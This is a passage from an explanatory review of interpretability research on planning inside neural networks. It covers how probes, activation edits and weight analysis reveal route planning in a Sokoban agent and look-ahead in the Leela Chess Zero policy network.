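where k is the class that the researchers want. The probe's score for that class then rises from w_k · g to w_k · g + |w_k|². The probe is therefore bound to see more of the new arrow, whatever the network does with it. The real test is whether the agent pushes the box along the long route and still finishes the level, and only that counted as a success.

The researchers inserted an arrow for only the first push of the long route. In the examples they show, the decoded plan contained the rest after four steps, so the network had continued the route from that arrow.

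Agent-Shortcut levels work the same way, but with the agent's own path. All the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, which the agent can reach by a short or a long route. Bush and colleagues tested 200 levels of each type with five separately trained sets of probes. As a control, they again used vectors from randomly initialised probes. The table gives the average share of levels that the agent solved by taking the longer route.

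| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent-Shortcut, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box-Shortcut, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box-Shortcut, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These results are the main evidence that the decoded plans guide the agent. The comparison with random vectors is clearest for boxes at layer 3. Elsewhere the random vectors did surprisingly well, and their success varied widely from one set to another, with a standard deviation of 33 to 38 percentage points in the Agent-Shortcut levels. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance along the short route can sometimes divert the agent from it. The 200 levels are rotations and reflections of 25 designs, so they amount to fewer than 200 independent tests.

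In another test, Bush and colleagues left out the "never" vectors and added only the arrows for the long way. Success fell in both types of level, but much further in Agent-Shortcut levels. The very high Agent-Shortcut figures therefore depend heavily on marking squares as places to avoid, and a network that had a map of good and bad squares instead of a plan could also respond to those marks. The Box-Shortcut percentages are lower, but they are better evidence of a plan because they depend more on the network taking up an arrow and extending it.

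A later experiment on FAR AI's agent supports the same ranking. In their work on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change that agent's next action. Vectors from box-movement probes succeeded 82.5% of the time, but vectors from agent-movement probes succeeded only 20.7% of the time. Part of the reason is that the agent's own planned path matters only when it isn't pushing a box, and the test included both situations. Changing selected memory channels directly worked better (86.3% for boxes and 53.2% for the agent), and the researchers concluded that the probes had partly relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

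### When the plans appear in training

If the agent uses these plans to benefit from extra time, the plans and the benefit should appear together during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million training steps for the first 50 million. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels it could solve only after waiting five steps. Copies with more decodable plans gained more from waiting, with a strong correlation between the two. Both developed mostly early in training. The copies whose plans improved most during the waiting steps also tended to gain the most levels.

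The timing fits the planning explanation, but it adds only a little to the evidence from the interventions, because many abilities improve together early in training. An agent at that stage also moves haphazardly, so a probe would have trouble predicting its future moves even if the network represented all of them.

### Other networks and another game

The main agent has an unusual architecture, with several ticks per move and a memory shaped like the board. Bush and colleagues therefore repeated parts of the study on three other Sokoban agents.

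A DRC with nine layers and a single tick per move is close to an ordinary recurrent network. After 100 million training steps, it solved 94.2% of unseen levels. Probes found the box routes reliably at layers 6 to 8 and the agent's path at layers 8 and 9, and the plans became more accurate during waiting steps. Interventions also worked, though the researchers had to multiply the probe vectors by four. Changing the box route was much more effective at layer 6 than at layer 8, even though the probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8. The network may compute the routes at layer 6 and keep a copy in later layers, where changing it comes too late.

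The opposite design, one layer with nine ticks, solved 84.9% of unseen levels after the same amount of training. Its plans were decodable and improved with extra ticks, and the interventions succeeded more often than random vectors did. But this agent solved hardly any more levels after waiting, so plans can apparently improve with time without much effect on performance.

The third agent was a ResNet with 24 blocks and no recurrence, trained for 250 million steps. Probe accuracy rose until about layer 10 for the boxes' routes and about layer 16 for the agent's path, then declined in both cases. The network thus seemed to work out the boxes' routes before its own. Bush and colleagues show its plans over the first ten layers in four levels, and in two of those levels it had a working plan by layer 10.

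Interventions on the ResNet, again with vectors four times as large, were very successful at the first layer, where the probes were less accurate than at later layers. The researchers suggest that the network forms a rough plan there and refines it afterwards. But little computation has happened by the first layer, so its activations may still mostly describe the board. Adding a vector there might work by making a square look blocked. In their conference talk, Bush and colleagues call the ResNet evidence preliminary, which seems right. If it holds up, this kind of planning requires neither repeated ticks nor memory.

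There is less evidence from a second game, Mini PacMan, in which an agent collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it, and can eat the ghosts for 20 turns after swallowing a power pill. The researchers trained a DRC(3,3) on 13×13 mazes for 250 million steps. The network barely represented agent approach direction, the concept that had worked in Sokoban. After some experimentation, the researchers found that 1×1 probes could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. 3×3 probes were much better than 1×1 probes at predicting the directions as well, so the network may spread that information over neighbouring squares, or the larger probes may infer the directions from the squares to be visited.

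The paths decoded from the Mini PacMan agent often led to a pill or an edible ghost, and they changed more than the Sokoban plans did. The fixed 16-step horizon probably only roughly matches what the network represents. Bush and colleagues did not report interventions on this agent, so the results show that some of its future behavior can be decoded, but not that a plan guides that behavior.

### Does the agent evaluate its plans?

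The Sokoban agent clearly meets two of the three conditions in Bush and colleagues' definition. The probes recover connected routes before the agent follows them, so it forms plans, even if their overall order is unclear. The interventions show that these plans influence its actions. It is less clear whether the agent evaluates the plans by predicting their consequences.

The agent does represent some consequences of its moves, because a box route is a prediction of what those moves will do to the board. Bush and colleagues argue that the agent's memory serves as an implicit model of the environment. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, an online summary of the research, adds that this isn't a true world model, because it doesn't approximate the full dynamics of the game.

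Evaluation also requires that a bad predicted outcome counts against the plan. The revised routes seem to fit this, and in several of them the problem lay outside the route's own squares, such as another box that the agent would no longer be able to reach. But a simpler explanation is that the network might first plan the obvious route between a box and a target because little information has arrived from the rest of the board in the first few ticks, then plan a better route as more arrives. It would reach the same final plan whether or not it had ever considered the first one, so it would not have evaluated the first plan.

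The shortcut experiments can't show which of these explanations is correct. An experiment counts as a success when the agent carries out the worse of two plans while the researchers suppress the better one.

The most relevant intervention used 200 corridor levels of the kind described earlier, none of which the agent could solve without waiting. Bush and colleagues added one arrow for the agent's own path at the entrance, as if the agent already planned to walk into the corridor. This enabled it to solve levels it otherwise failed. The intervention was highly successful at layer 2, where an arrow for pushing the first box aside did no better than a random vector. At layer 3, the box arrow was much more effective than the path arrow. They infer that the network detects conflicts within its plan at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3, and then changes the box's route.

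That is causal evidence that a planned later step can overturn a harmful first push, and it is stronger evidence than the pictures of revised routes. It does not show that the network assigns a value to each plan and picks the best, since the network could resolve a conflict between two arrows without comparing plans. A more direct test would be to insert an impossible route into a level where the network would not have drawn it, stop intervening, and see whether the network removes that route more often than an equally unfamiliar one that works.

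## How the Sokoban network builds and prunes a plan

Bush and colleagues showed that routes appear inside the network and guide the agent, but not which computations build the routes or remove bad ones. In their 2025 paper on path channels, published at ICLR in 2026, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for those computations in the weights of FAR AI's open DRC(3,3), which they partially reverse-engineered. Activations change with every position, but the weights are the same on every level, so an explanation based on weights should also cover untested levels.

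### Path channels

Each layer has 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of these numbers taken across all the squares, so it forms a map of the board. The three layers have 96 channels, and in many of them the researchers could see the agent's future moves.

They call these path channels. Each one usually stands for a direction, and high activation at a square means that the agent plans to push a box in that direction from there or, in some channels, to walk that way. Three active squares in a row in a box-right channel mean that the agent will push a box right three times. The maps are hard to recognise because many are shifted by a square or two from the board and some mark planned moves with negative numbers.

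| Group | Number of channels | What the channels mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave a square |
| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the agent will leave a square |
| Combined | 29 | Planned moves in several directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's very next move |
| Entities | 8 | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Nothing clear |

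The first three groups make up the 59 path channels.

The researchers assigned these labels by eye, then checked them by trying to reconstruct each channel's activations from simple features of the level. For the box channels, reconstructions from the present board alone had an average correlation of 0.21 with the real activations. Adding the agent's future moves raised this to 0.66. The correlation also rose from 0.23 to 0.48 for the combined channels and from 0.16 to 0.40 for the unlabelled channels, so some of the unlabelled channels may carry parts of the plan too.

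A level may require two pushes off the same square in different directions at different times. Bush and colleagues labelled each square only with the next push, so their probes could not show both. FAR AI's network stores the two pushes in separate channels. Short-term channels cover about the next 10 steps, and long-term channels cover about steps 10 to 50. This fits an earlier finding by Taufeeque and colleagues that the network's plan predicts actions about 50 steps ahead.

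Suppose the agent will push a box right from a square now and push a box down from the same square later. The right arrow is in the short-term right channel, and the down arrow is in the long-term down channel. While the right arrow is active, it strongly inhibits the short-term down channel. After the agent makes the first push, the right arrow disappears, the inhibition ends, and the down arrow moves into the short-term down channel.

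### Do the path channels hold the plan?

Bush and colleagues read each layer's memory, c, while the path channels are in the layer's output, h. Taufeeque and colleagues found that replacing c with its average at the start of every step reduced the agent's performance by about 21%. Doing the same to h left the agent unable to solve any level. The network therefore seems to carry most of its information from step to step through h.

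The researchers then disrupted the memory of selected channels and tested the agent on medium levels. Disrupting all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while disrupting the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Disrupting more channels would probably do more damage regardless of what they contained, so the researchers also disrupted 37 path channels chosen at random. That cut the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times the drop from disrupting the 37 other channels.

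This shows that the agent needs the information in the path channels, but not that it uses the information as directions. The editing experiment mentioned earlier is better evidence for that, because the researchers often changed the agent's next action by editing the box and agent channels. Editing the next-action channels was also highly effective, as expected, since they are so close to the output.

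### Drawing a route

Because the encoder is linear, the researchers could merge it with the weights that follow it into single filters and see directly which objects activate which channels. The merged filter for a box-right channel activates squares just to the right of a box or the agent and just to the left of a target. These squares are the first pieces of a route at each end.

The recurrent layers then extend the pieces through their kernels, the small grids of weights that combine neighbouring squares. Taufeeque and colleagues found kernels that copy an arrow to the next square in the same direction, and others that start an arrow in a new direction. Leaving out the gates and the division into layers, the update for a box-right channel R amounts roughly to

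R_new(x, y) = a · R(x − 1, y) + b · R(x + 1, y) + t · [D(x, y − 1) + D(x + 1, y)] − k · D(x, y) + e(x, y)

where D is a box-down channel, x counts squares from the left and y counts them from the top.

- The term with **a** extends a route forwards. A box pushed right from the square on the left lands here, and by default the route continues to the right.
- The term with **b** extends a route backwards. If the plan needs a box on the square to the right, pushing it right from here would get it there.
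- The term with **t** makes turns. A box pushed down from the square above could turn right here, and a box that must go down from the next square could get there from here.
- The term with **k** makes different directions compete at the same square.
- The last term, **e**, is the contribution of the board itself: positive near boxes and targets, and negative at obstacles.

The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route normally continues straight until something stops it. Without opposing input, the straight kernels would also extend a route past its target or back over its box. In a box-right channel the researchers examined, negative contributions from the encoder and from channels that mark targets cancelled this unwanted extension.

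A similar process connects the boxes' routes to the agent's movements. The network copies each planned push into an agent channel, shifted by one square because the agent must stand behind the box. The agent channels then use their own extension kernels to find a path to the box. The next-action channels pick out the move at the agent's current square and spread it across the board, and the final layers turn it into an action. After the move, the new image of the board cancels the arrow the agent just followed.

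Each convolution carries an arrow only one square, but the layers hold several copies of the plan, so a route can grow by several squares in one game step. On one 20×20 level, arrows reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within four steps.

If layers serve partly to extend routes, an agent with fewer layers should start with a less complete plan and catch up later. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron et al., 2026) reports this pattern in similar Sokoban agents that go through their layers once per move. Probes initially recovered more of the future path from a four-layer agent than from a two-layer one. The two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves, and the agents performed almost identically. The study did not examine the agents' kernels, so these agents may extend their plans in some other way.

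The mechanism also explains why the agent failed on zigzag corridors larger than 15×15, which had looked like evidence against a general planning procedure. Taufeeque and colleagues found that activations fade as a route gets longer, and training on small boards had made the kernels only strong enough for small boards. Multiplying the kernels that update h by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25×25 with no further training. At 1.4, on another large level, the plan got stuck in a loop and the other activations became chaotic. This is some of the best evidence in the paper, because the researchers used their explanation to repair the failure.

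### Backing out of a dead end

The researchers traced one dead end in detail on a 20×20 level. A route grew upwards from the target in a box-down channel. At a junction, D1, it continued upwards instead of turning off to the side because the straight kernels are stronger. It hit a wall at D2 and turned, then hit another wall at D3.

The wall made the activation at D3 strongly negative. Extension kernels copy negative activations as well as positive ones, so the negative activation spread back along the route towards D2 and weakened the arrow at D1. That arrow had been suppressing the weaker side turning at D1, which now became active. The route grew along the side turning and joined the route coming from the box.

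This works in both directions because the network has forward and backward kernels. The forward kernels spread negative activation along a route that grew backwards from a target, and the backward kernels spread it along a route that grew forwards from a box.

To test this explanation, the researchers turned the negative activations at the walls near D3 into positive ones of the same size. The network no longer backed out, and its plan ran through the wall. They repeated the test on 512 levels, at moments when an arrow lost more than half its strength in a single step after a neighbouring square turned negative. Reversing the neighbour's sign kept the arrow from weakening in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to short-term channels also using negative activation for other purposes, including the competition between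 directions.

The test slightly overstates the effect of removing the negative signal, because the extension kernels would also use the positive number at the neighbouring square to strengthen the arrow. Setting that square to zero would separate the two effects.

Backtracking still provides direct evidence on whether the agent evaluates its plans, which the pictures of revised routes could not show. In the D3 example, the network abandoned the first route because it hit a wall. When the researchers removed the signal of that collision, the network kept the bad route. So the network responds to where a route leads, but in this example it only detects that the route is blocked, which is much simpler than estimating how much reward the route would earn.

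A network can also remove dead ends without first proposing a route. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an earlier FAR AI project from 2023 on a convolutional network that solves loop-free mazes. The network marks dead ends as negative and spreads the marks to each junction. If every branch that reaches the junction is negative, it marks the junction negative too and continues. Only the path between the two goals remains. The Sokoban network also spreads negative marks from square to square, but it applies them to routes it has already started to draw.

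### Choosing between two routes

Backtracking can't help when two routes both work. In one of the researchers' levels, the agent can push a box to its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down.

At first, the network draws both routes, and the down arrow at the box's square is only slightly stronger than the right arrow. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another at each square, so the down arrow weakens the right arrow more than the right arrow weakens it. Within the first two steps, the down arrow dominates and the other route disappears. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

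An invented example shows how a tiny lead can decide which arrow wins. Suppose the two arrows start at strengths of 0.51 and 0.49, and in each round an arrow's new strength is 1.5 times its own strength minus half the other's. The gap doubles every round, so the strengths are 0.52 and 0.48 after one round, 0.54 and 0.46 after two, and 0.82 and 0.18 after five. After six rounds, the weaker arrow has fallen below zero.

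When the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. This is causal evidence that the routes normally suppress each other, and it shows that the network can represent alternative routes at the same time. Long-term channels don't take part in this competition, so the network can store a later move in a different direction without the current plan erasing it.

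The network does not always keep the shortest route. In another level, the researchers wrote two routes into its starting state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each lacking its last two squares. The network completed both and kept the longer one, whose arrows reached the target with higher activation. When the longer route lacked three squares instead of two, the network kept the shorter one. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network selects the route that connects first. That is normally the shorter route, because routes grow square by square.

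### How it differs from textbook search

If every position allows b moves and the solution takes d moves, a conventional search from one end may have to examine about b^d positions. A bidirectional search, which starts at both ends and meets in the middle, examines about 2 · b^(d/2). With three moves per position and a ten-move solution, that is 486 positions instead of 59,049. The network gains much less from starting at both ends because it updates all squares in parallel, so the number of rounds it needs is only roughly halved.

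| | Textbook bidirectional search | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Complete positions, with the agent and every box | Arrows on squares, with separate routes for each box and copies in each layer |
| How it moves ahead | Applies the rules of the game to a position | Extends arrows with learned kernels |
| What it tries first | The next position in a queue, or the most promising one | Straight extensions before turns, on many routes at once |
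| At a dead end | Takes another position from the queue | Spreads negative activation back along the route |
| How it chooses | Lowest total cost | Strongest activation |
| Guarantee | The shortest solution, with a correct stopping rule | None |

The most important difference from a textbook search is probably that the network lacks a single board state. A textbook search can examine the whole board as it would look after three pushes, including any new obstacle that a moved box creates. Taufeeque and colleagues instead found separate routes laid over the same board. Extending and backtracking along one box's route don't by themselves explain how Bush and colleagues' agent gave up a push that would have cut it off from a different box.

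The extension kernels resemble a transition model, the part of a planner that predicts the result of each action. They encode how each move changes the position of a box or the agent, and the researchers describe them as part of a learned transition model. They are not a complete model of Sokoban, which would also have to predict how a move affects the other boxes.

Their account of the weights is also incomplete. The kernels show clear patterns when averaged over channels, but most individual box-down kernels don't match the idealised pattern. The researchers can't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent's starting position by a single square sometimes changes the plan. They analysed only one network. They expect other DRC(3,3) agents trained on Sokoban to work the same way, but they haven't checked.

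### Is there a value function?

In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, and planners use it to choose between possible futures. In the fuller 2025 account, Taufeeque and colleagues argued that the strength of the path channels works like a value function. Strong arrows remain after directions compete, while negative activation carries information about obstacles back to earlier choices. They concluded that the network chooses the highest-value pieces of its plans.

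The researchers' own experiment with the two routes is evidence against taking this literally. The agent loses points with every step, so a value function that matched its reward would rate the 7-square route higher, yet the network kept the 13-square one. The researchers acknowledge that the path channels don't represent a plan's length. They suspect that another output, trained to estimate future reward, counts active squares in the path channels, but that output is separate from the competition that selects a route.

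The abstract published at ICLR is worded more cautiously. It describes the algorithm as "planning-like" and doesn't mention a value function. In the conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say they can identify "sort of a value function" and give the competition between directions as the example. They also call the network a mesa-optimiser, though whether it qualifies depends partly on how much evaluation that term requires.

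The evidence better supports the cautious wording. Activation strength acts partly like a value function because it determines which route survives. But it mostly reflects how easily a route can grow and connect, and nobody has shown that it tracks the reward the agent would receive.

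## Look-ahead in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero

The training of Leela's policy network is harder to classify than the Sokoban agent's. Researchers sometimes call Leela's networks reward-trained and sometimes supervised, and each description fits part of the training.

### Where reward enters

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, and its networks learn from the same two targets, search visits and game results. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a loop in which the network plays games against itself using MCTS, learns from them, and then plays the next games.

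Game results affect the move probabilities only through the search. Sandmann and colleagues give the rule that Leela's search uses at each step. It follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √n(s) / (1 + n(s, a))

where n again counts visits, P(s, a) is the policy network's probability for the move, and c sets how strongly the search follows the network's suggestions. Q(s, a) is the average evaluation of the positions that the search reached through the move. The program scores checkmates and draws exactly. For other positions, it takes the value output's probability of a win minus its probability of a loss.

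Reward affects the policy indirectly. The results of games train the value output, which changes Q, and Q changes the visit counts that the policy learns from. Training never makes a move more likely just because the network played it and went on to win.

Jenner and colleagues studied T82-768x15x24h, or T82 for short, which was the strongest officially supported Leela network when their project began. T82 learned by supervised training on MCTS results from an earlier model, rather than going through this loop itself. They note that the objective is similar, because networks in the loop also learn to match a search. But unlike T82, a network in the loop influences its own training data, because it guides the search and its games determine which positions come up.

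Leela's developers have trained later transformers the same way. Generating games takes by far the most computation in the AlphaZero process, because each position requires hundreds of network evaluations. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) reused 500 million games from an older reinforcement learning run and saw no loss of quality in early tests. Monroe and colleagues found that it hardly mattered whether a convolutional network or a transformer had guided the search that generated the games, and concluded that the strength of the search matters far more.

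Both descriptions can apply to the same network. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, describe a later Leela transformer, BT4, as the product of supervised distillation, while *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) places it in the self-play reinforcement learning tradition. Miłosz and colleagues then trained BT4 on the outcomes of games it played without search, which raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9%. This extra stage is reward training in the same sense as the Sokoban agent's. T82 had no such stage, so any look-ahead it contains came from matching search results.

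### One token for every square

T82 is a transformer with 15 layers and, by Jenner and colleagues' count, 109 million parameters. It handles each of the 64 squares like a token in a language model. Each square has its own vector of 768 numbers, which every layer updates.

Attention heads move information between squares. Each head computes a weight for every ordered pair of squares (64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs), which sets how much information one square receives from the other. The receiving square is the query and the sending square is the key. The network has 24 heads in each of its 15 layers, for a total of 360 heads and about 1.5 million of these weights.

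At the end, the network scores each move using only two vectors, one for the square the piece leaves (the source) and one for the square it lands on (the target). It then removes illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. This design led Jenner and colleagues to their main hypothesis, that if the network represents future moves, it might also store them on their source or target squares.

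T82 normally receives the seven previous positions along with the current one. For activation patching, the researchers wanted to make small changes to a position, but they could not easily invent a matching history. Leaving out the history or making one up usually had little effect, but it sometimes changed the output a lot. They therefore fine-tuned the network to behave the same with or without a history. The fine-tuned copy, which they used in all their experiments, played as well as the original.

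Even without search, the network plays far better than most amateurs. A bot that used only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Sandmann and colleagues later tested T82 on the same site, with some randomness in its opening moves, and measured ratings between 2099 and 2306 depending on the time limit.

### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has a single winning first move and comes with a principal variation at least three moves long, counting each player's turn as one move. Many of these puzzles are easy to solve by recognising a familiar pattern, so the researchers used a much weaker network, Little Demon 2, to remove them. It has only 390,000 parameters. A puzzle stayed in the dataset if

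- Little Demon 2 gave no more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves,
- T82 gave at least 50% to every one of the solver's moves, and
- Little Demon 2 gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply.

The last condition matters because if the opponent had two good replies, the solver's next move would depend on which reply the opponent chose, and the researchers would not know which future move to look for. Similarly, they left out puzzles that T82 fails because the network might represent any of many wrong lines, while there is only one right line. Sandmann and colleagues later examined some of these failures. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

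In the puzzle that Jenner and colleagues use as their main example, White moves a knight to g6, giving check to the king on h8. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, which opens the h-file, the column in front of the king. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Without the rook move, White would have given up the knight for nothing.

Passing the filter doesn't show that a puzzle requires look-ahead. This puzzle passed, so Little Demon 2 must have given the rook move a probability of no more than 10%, even though the move is immediate checkmate. A larger network might need only better heuristics, not look-ahead, to solve puzzles that defeat such a weak network.

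Jenner and colleagues chose the cut-offs by looking at a few puzzles and didn't tune them on their results. But Jenner explains in an online post about the work that earlier experiments on unfiltered puzzles gave noisy results with often small effects, and that adding the weaker network immediately made the results cleaner. The average effects therefore describe positions in which this mechanism is unusually easy to see.

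### The square where the rook will land

Activation patching required a corrupted version of each puzzle in which the winning move was bad for a subtle reason. The researchers generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept the candidates that cut T82's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly changed Little Demon 2's probability for it. From these, they picked the one that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities least. In the example, the change is on h6.

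They then ran T82 on the original puzzle and replaced the vector of one square, after one layer, with its value from the corrupted position. They measured the effect as the fall in the log odds of the winning move,

log(p / (1 − p))

where p is its probability. They repeated this for every square and layer.

In early layers, the most important square is necessarily the one that was changed, h6 in the example, because the two runs at first differ only there. In late layers, it is the target of the first move, g6, as expected, because the network computes the move's score partly from that square. More interestingly, the target of the third move, h4, becomes important in the middle layers.

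Patching the third move's target square after layer 10 lowers the log odds by an average of 1.88 across all the puzzles, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers found the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the changed square and the two targets. These largest effects averaged only 0.55, which would take 50% to about 37%. The comparison is demanding because the third move's target was chosen in advance, while the other square was chosen afterwards for having the largest effect.

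The network outputs a choice of first move, and its score for moving the knight to g6 doesn't directly use the vector on h4. Information stored at h4 must therefore pass through the remaining layers to affect that score.

The square of the opponent's reply doesn't have a similarly large effect. Jenner and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest two reasons. The replies in this dataset are mostly obvious, so the network may need little computation to find them. Hiding the opponent's best reply also shouldn't make the first move look worse, and the experiment measures a fall in that move's log odds. They also don't know why the network seems to store information mainly on target squares rather than source squares.

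In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, as when the pawn takes the knight on g6, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. Sacrifices are probably harder for the weak network, so the filter kept more of them. This overlap doesn't explain the weak role of the reply, which is also weak in puzzles where the two squares differ. But nearly all the effects that Jenner and colleagues report are smaller in those puzzles. Some of the components they found may specialise in sacrifices, in which case the averages overstate the importance of look-ahead in other kinds of tactics.

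### Heads that connect the moves

To find out how information gets from h4 to g6, the researchers patched the output of one attention head at a time. L12H12, the twelfth head in layer 12, had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. The researchers describe this as moving information backward in time, from a later move to an earlier one.

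They tested this by setting that single weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The order of the layers is also consistent with this, because the third move's square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's square matters more after layer 12.

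This is a large effect for one number out of 1.5 million, but it is below 1.5 in most puzzles, so there must be other routes for the information, or many puzzles in which the network doesn't depend on it. When the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, removing the other 4,095 weights in L12H12 does more damage than removing the single one, which suggests that the head serves a different function in those puzzles.

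A second group of heads seems to compute what the third move would achieve. By inspecting attention weights, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do this for bishops and 29 for rooks. Monroe and Chalmers found that most heads in a later, larger Leela transformer were of this kind. These heads kept their attention pattern even when the piece was no longer on the board, so they seem to be a general mechanism for computing which squares a piece could reach.

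If the network considers a rook on h4, the rook heads are a natural way to compute what the rook would attack from there. The researchers therefore blocked these heads from carrying information out of the third move's target square. They left only the connection to the square the piece would come from, so that the network could still represent the move but not its effects. They used only puzzles that continue beyond the third move, so that there were later moves to compute.

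This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect. The result applies to many more puzzles than the L12H12 result and comes closer to showing that the network evaluates a future move. It isn't conclusive, because the experiment also removes information the rook heads carry about pieces already on the same row and column as h4.

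According to the conference version of the paper by Jenner and colleagues, the findings also hold for the network's value output, probably because the value and policy outputs share layers.

### Reading the third move

The patching experiments show that the third move's target square matters, but not that the network marks it as the place where a piece will land. For this, the researchers trained a probe. They modelled it on the way an attention head computes its weights, since L12H12 already seemed to pick out the right square. For every square y, the probe computes

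score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t)

where h_y is the network's vector for that square, h_t is its vector for the first move's target, and U and V are learned matrices that reduce each vector from 768 numbers to 32. Because the score depends on both vectors together, the probe is bilinear. It predicts that the third move will land on the square with the highest score. A similar probe then predicts which square the piece will come from.

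They trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy for the target square mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. On a randomly initialised copy of the network, the same kind of probe got 15%, so most of the 92% depends on what T82 learned. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the procedure and got 90%.

The probe's high score is partly due to the dataset, which the researchers limited to puzzles where the third move is predictable and T82 chooses it when it reaches that position. The probe would probably do much worse in ordinary positions, where several continuations are reasonable.

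Jenner told Filan (2024), in the AI-risk podcast episode *38.3*, that the probe alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret. When the researchers subtracted the probe's direction from the activations, the network often played worse, but random changes did similar harm. They had not shown that adding a probe vector could make the network choose a different move. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues wrote a route into the agent's memory and the agent followed it. Without such a result for T82, the evidence that it acts on a readable plan is weaker, though there is strong evidence that it uses information about the third move.

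### Look-ahead or a very good pattern?

A commenter on Jenner's post argued that all these results could come from recognising patterns that span several moves. A network might learn that moving the knight to g6 often works when the king is on h8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn the exceptions, such as a black knight that guards h4 or a black bishop that can drop back to h6 to block the check. Such a network would also fail if researchers removed the information from h4. But it would have learned a long list of conditions for one tactic, and could not handle a combination it had never seen.

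Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between the two. A network could learn the pattern for these exact squares, for any rook checkmate along the h-file, for rook checkmates in general, or for any move that traps a valuable piece. Jenner placed T82 somewhere in the middle, citing the attention heads, which seem to do the same job across many positions. The commenter accepted that the network has general components for facts such as which squares a bishop can reach, but thought a pattern recogniser would use them too.

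The commenter proposed an experiment that could help settle this. A network would be trained to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced checkmate, with one tactic left out of the checkmate examples but kept in the best-move examples. A network that follows its own predicted moves to the end of the line should still recognise checkmates that use this tactic, while one that relies on patterns should miss them because it never saw that pattern labelled as checkmate. The commenter expected the network to fail, while Jenner expected it to succeed for a narrow tactic and was unsure about a broad one.

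This is a good objection, and Jenner and colleagues' experiments don't rule it out. But they do show that T82 stores where a piece will land two moves later and uses information from that square to choose its current move. This counts as look-ahead, whether or not the network could do the same with an unfamiliar tactic.

It is harder to say how often the network relies on look-ahead. The researchers selected puzzles to make look-ahead likely, but some still show no effect. Jenner told Filan that they could explain many of these cases after looking at them, but that this perhaps shouldn't convince anyone else. They also found informally that the mechanisms were much less common in random positions. Jenner guessed that the network always looks ahead to some extent, but that heuristics often determine the move without it.

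### One line, not several

Jenner and colleagues' published experiments follow only the one correct line of each puzzle, so they can't show whether T82's look-ahead is part of a search.

Several procedures would produce the same results. The network might identify a desirable checkmate and search for a move that prepares it. It might evaluate several first moves by the best continuation of each. Or it might follow only one promising line and, if that line fails, select a move that appears safe. Only the second procedure compares lines of play.

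Jenner suspects that T82 sometimes compares lines, and described an informal test to Filan. The researchers set up positions in which either of two first moves led to checkmate. The network still evaluated the position as winning when they interfered with its representation of one move, but when they interfered with both, the evaluation fell by more than the two separate effects combined. One would expect this if the network had found both routes and needed only one. The researchers had no easy way to find many suitable puzzles, so they tried only a few and never published the test. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later examined alternative lines with the same fine-tuned network.

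## How far Leela looks ahead and when its answer is overridden

Jenner and colleagues traced a single line of play to its third move. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz used the same fine-tuned copy of T82 to look for the fifth and seventh moves, and for signs that the network represents a second line. These counts include both players' moves, so the seventh move is the solver's fourth.

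### Up to the seventh move

T82 handles a puzzle differently when the opponent's reply captures the piece that has just moved. Cruz therefore sorted the puzzles by the squares on which the moves land. In the label 112, each digit stands for one move, and the repeated 1 means the first two moves land on the same square. In a 11223 puzzle, the opponent's first two replies each capture the piece that has just moved, and the solver then moves to a new square.

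In most groups of five-move puzzles, patching the fifth move's target square lowered the log odds of the winning first move. The size of the effect depended on the last three moves.

| Last three moves | Example | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
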